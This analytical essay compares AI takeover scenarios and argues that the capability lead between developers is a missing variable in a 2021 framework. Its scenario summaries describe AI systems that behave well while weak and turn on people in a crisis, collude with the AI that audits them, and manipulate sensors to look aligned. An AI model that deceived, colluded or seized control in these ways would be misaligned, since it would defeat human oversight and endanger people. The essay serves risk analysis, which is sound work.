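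They listed six other properties that help in thinking about takeovers: how far the AIs can plan and act on their own, how general their abilities are, how strongly competition pushes people to deploy dangerous systems, how the takeover becomes irreversible, how similar the systems are, and whether they cooperate or fight. None of the nine properties measures the capability gap between developers.

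### The gap that each scenario needs

Two of the seven scenarios are fast. In "Brain in a box", the story most people remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes over.

The "Flash economy" scenario comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). On day 1, a company releases open-source bargaining software, which developers use to build automated organisations that make deals and run businesses. Five of these exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories. One expands faster than the others, but they avoid conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. The factories eventually use up the land, water and oxygen that people need.

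In the other five scenarios, AI improves gradually. Paul Christiano wrote three of them. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", people hand more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, and lose control without any decisive moment. In part 2, the systems learn to seek influence, behave well while they are weak, and turn on people during a crisis such as a war. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (April 2021), the systems try to make the world look good to people. People keep fixing problems, such as a factory's AI colluding with the AI that audits it, until the systems find it easier to control the sensors than to improve the world.

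Critch's "Production Web" resembles his flash economy but unfolds more slowly. Competing companies build management software, and firms that don't automate fall behind. The automated firms come to trade mostly with one another, and people can't stop them. In the last scenario, Kokotajlo's, many AI systems spread through the economy until one buys more hardware, improves itself and pulls ahead of the rest.

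The table's third column gives what Clarke, Martin or the scenario's own writer says about the gap. The last column is inferred from the story.

| Scenario | Speed and polarity | Stated about the gap | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast, one system | The first system is the only one | The lead is longer than the takeover, which could take days |
| Flash economy | Fast, several systems | Developers share or leak the breakthrough quickly | Followers catch up within weeks |
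| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow, many systems | Nothing | Almost any gap would fit, since one developer could sell all the systems |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow, many systems | Nothing in Clarke and Martin's account | Competitors are close enough to make holding back costly |
| Production Web | Slow, many systems | Competing companies build on one published algorithm | Little or no gap between the companies that build the tools |
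| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow, many systems | Nothing | Many systems are dangerous by the time of the crisis, whoever built them |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow, one system | One group gets a significant lead, originally put at about four months to three years | The lead survives leaks and spying |

Clarke and Martin stated the gap most clearly for the flash economy and Kokotajlo's scenario, where speed alone would suggest the wrong polarity. A fast takeoff would normally leave one system in control, so in the flash economy someone has to share the breakthrough before one group can monopolise it. A slow takeoff would normally let others catch up, so in Kokotajlo's scenario one project has to get unusually far ahead. In the other scenarios, a reader can guess the polarity from the speed without thinking about the gap.

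### Why the framework worked without the lead

Clarke and Martin gave one reason for their choice, that their three variables were enough to distinguish the scenarios they discussed. This is true. Speed and polarity separate brain in a box, the flash economy and Kokotajlo's scenario from the other four, which are slow, have many systems, and differ in how badly aligned those systems are. Adding the lead as a variable wouldn't have separated any scenarios that the framework had lumped together.

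Martin gave another partial explanation in a follow-up written with Clarke's help. Nobody has time to respond in a fast scenario, but something else has to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years in a slow one. He attributed this mainly to competitive pressure.

The other reasons here are a reconstruction, because neither Clarke nor Martin explained why they had no variable for the lead.

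The lead is one cause of polarity, the number of systems that take over, and Clarke and Martin recorded polarity as an outcome. That count is enough to sort finished scenarios, but predicting or changing how a scenario ends requires knowing the cause.

Speed could also stand in for the size of the lead, as long as everyone assumed roughly the same lead. If the lead is three months, a takeover that needs two weeks leaves rivals no time to build a comparable system, while one that needs two years leaves them plenty.

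Cotton-Barratt and Ord reasoned this way in an older note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought a takeoff lasting years or decades was more likely to lead to a highly multipolar world, partly because it could give competitors enough time "to bring alternatives up to speed". A takeoff lasting months, weeks or days might not give them enough time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord didn't say how far behind the competitors would be at the start.

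The scenarios also start either before or after the period in which a lead matters most. Brain in a box starts with a single system that nobody else can match, and the slow scenarios start with AI already spreading through the economy. In the months between those two points, one company has a dangerous system that its rivals don't yet have, and it must decide what to do. Martin's follow-up lists the human decisions that each scenario depends on, such as building very powerful AI, releasing it, automating the economy with it and responding badly to warnings, but none is a choice by the leader to stop while it is still ahead. He mentions halting research only as something that must not happen for a scenario to play out.

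Another reason is that Clarke and Martin classified AI systems, not the companies that build them. Their polarity variable counts the systems that take over. One developer could sell thousands of copies of its model to police forces, banks and factories, and a takeover would then involve many systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the creators of a commercial system to license copies for various uses. A multipolar outcome is therefore possible even when one developer has a very large lead.

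Critch had his own reason for not focusing on who was ahead. He compared some dangerous processes to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may be at the front at different times, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person comes back. He told the Production Web story in three versions. In one, companies automate management first. In another, they automate engineering first, and in the third, banks adapt instead of being bypassed. All three end with human extinction. On this view, aligning or shutting down the leading company's AI wouldn't be enough, because competition would push another company into its place.

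Critch also uses the restaurant comparison to point out that it can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member, which resembles the case for an agreed slowdown over a pause by one company. But the distance between the walkers matters, since stopping someone who is an hour ahead gives the others an hour to change their minds.

Finally, writers in 2021 had much less to measure. Epoch AI's published lag studies compare open-weight and closed models only as far back as 2023. In 2021, few people outside the field were comparing monthly releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and no one could download a model nearly as good as the best closed one and compare their scores on a shared index. A writer could have assumed a six-month lead, as later writers did, but would have had little evidence for the number.

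### The lead in earlier work

The frameworks had no variable for the lead, but researchers were already debating it. Bostrom discussed how long leads last and what they are worth, and Armstrong and colleagues included the leader's margin over the second team in their 2013 race model. Kokotajlo's soft takeoff argument is entirely about how far ahead a project can get, and Clarke and Martin included it among their seven takeover scenarios.

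The most direct counterexample is a table. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, compares the views of five thinkers. One column is for whether a single AI project can get massively ahead, either by investing far more than others or by turning a small lead into a large one:

| View | Does one project suddenly have much better AI than everyone else combined? | Can one project get massively ahead? |
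|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | No | Yes |
| Hanson's slow takeoff | No | No |
| Drexler's AI services | No | Probably not |

Both columns in the table compare a project with its rivals, which none of Clarke and Martin's variables does. The two answers differ only for Kokotajlo's view. According to a note under the table, his combination is unstable because a project with a decisive advantage could probably make a sudden jump in AI soon afterwards.

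The wiki page is undated, so it may have been written after the 2021 framework, although the views in it are older. It gives only yes-or-no answers, so it shows that Kokotajlo thought a small lead could grow, but not how small a lead he had in mind.

Another page on the same wiki, *Soft-hard takeoff*, tries to work out why Christiano didn't expect one project to dominate even though he expected very fast progress eventually. It guesses that he expected the runners-up to have AI almost as capable as the leader's and to be able to fight back fairly effectively. The page's writer had to reconstruct this assumption about the size of the lead.

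Martin and Clarke also understood that the lead could determine polarity, but they didn't need it to classify the six scenarios other than Kokotajlo's. A comment under their post, which collects points that didn't fit in the main text, raises the problem Kokotajlo had found in his own argument, that leads may shrink as everything speeds up. It concludes that a faster takeoff still makes it less likely that several systems survive, though how much less is highly uncertain. The follow-up also lists "achieves strong lead" among the decisions behind Kokotajlo's scenario.

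### What the 2021 survey asked experts

A survey from the same period had no question about the lead either. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reported answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted in August 2020. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that it had happened in each of five ways.

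The first scenario was a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The next two were the two parts of "What failure looks like", and the others were a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI. None of the published descriptions mentions how far apart the developers are. A catastrophe in which one company's system got ahead slowly, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, would have been hard to classify, because the system in the first scenario becomes dominant "quickly" and the next two scenarios don't have a single winner.

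On average, the researchers gave a probability of 16% to the single system and 34% to the two parts of "What failure looks like" together, so they seemed to think that a gradual loss of control to many systems was about twice as likely as a sudden takeover by one. One dominant company could have built many of those systems, so this isn't a forecast of small leads. The same applies to Clarke and Martin's framework.

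The respondents were also very unsure. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The option with the highest median, at 20%, was "other scenarios". Most of the scenarios that people described in their comments had never been written up in public, and the published summary doesn't describe them, so some may have depended on a lead.

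### How the lead became explicit

By 2023 the lead had become something a developer could use. Holden Karnofsky recommended four ways to reduce the risk from misaligned AI: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful AI company that was more careful than its competitors. He thought that if such a company were several months ahead of everyone else when it built its first roughly human-level systems, it could have them do huge amounts of alignment research or, if that failed, help produce convincing demonstrations of the danger.

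Karnofsky also thought a small lead for cautious developers could grow into a large one. He linked the lead to security as well, because a rival that needs months to steal a model stays behind for those months. He considered helping an AI company the riskiest of his four recommendations, since outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will behave well. He disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues had already connected a larger lead with more care, but in their model the leader chooses a safety level once, whereas Karnofsky described a company using a lead of a few months to do specific work.

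*AI 2027* (2025) gave the size of the gap on particular dates, and the gap was the main thing Veld changed from that scenario in January 2026.

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes an approach between those of the 2021 framework and *AI 2027*. Its five scenarios begin in mid-2025 and differ mainly in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether a single dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The second variable resembles polarity, but it concerns the number of developers during the race, whereas Clarke and Martin counted the AI systems that had won it.

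CFG shows the gaps between its fictional developers within the stories. In one ending, FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027, and rivals hire away its researchers to learn how. Four months later, an open-weight developer, OmniAI, releases a model almost as good. OmniAI adds protections against harmful modification, but a research collective gets past them by December, and criminals use the unprotected versions for a wave of automated hacking. In CFG's fastest scenario, FrontierAI publishes an open model five months behind its internal systems so that it can give the model away without losing its lead. Two days later, a Chinese competitor, UnboundAI, publishes models about as good.

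The same scenario shows why counting systems only at the end can mislead. In one of its endings, most of the world's advanced systems turn out to be misaligned, with different goals. They take over in 2032 and then jointly build a single successor that pursues a compromise between them. Under Clarke and Martin's variable, this could count as a takeover by many systems or by one. The size of the lead explains this outcome, because the competing developers stayed close enough to one another that no system could safely attack the rest.

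### A new variable or a finer reading

If the only question is how many systems end up in control, the lead mostly makes speed and polarity more precise. Clarke and Martin's fast scenarios with one winner correspond to a lead that lasts longer than the takeover. Most of their slow scenarios correspond to a lead shorter than the takeover, or one the leader gives away by selling its systems.

Speed and polarity can't replace the lead, though. Suppose two worlds in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a year, and a superintelligent system then needs two weeks to take over. The leader is a month ahead in the first world and 18 months ahead in the second. Either way, the first system wins before its rival is ready. Both worlds would get the same entries for speed, polarity and alignment, but the leader in the second could have stopped for a year to check its system and still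 been first, while the leader in the first had a month at most.

Competitive pressure, the closest to the lead of Clarke and Martin's other properties, isn't a substitute for it either. Martin listed several sources of competitive pressure, including profits, military rivalry, lobbying by those who benefit from AI, and misbehaviour that is hard to notice. A large lead would weaken the fear of being overtaken, but a company would still want to sell a profitable system, and its shareholders would still have a reason to oppose regulation.

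How much a lead helps also depends on hackability, a property Martin added in the follow-up to describe how well people can correct a system's misbehaviour with quick fixes. He thought intermediate hackability was the most dangerous, because when quick fixes work on weak systems but fail on strong ones, people become confident and hand over more power. If quick fixes always worked, there would be no disaster, and if they never did, repeated accidents would warn people early.

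A leader with extra months could use them to make more of these fixes, but in the race ending of *AI 2027* such fixes only hide the problem. In that middle case, a longer lead helps only if the leader uses it to check whether the fixes worked.

The lead is therefore a new variable for anyone deciding what to do, and one number would not be enough to describe it. In CFG's story about OmniAI, criminals would still have had a similar model within months even if FrontierAI had been a year ahead of every closed competitor.
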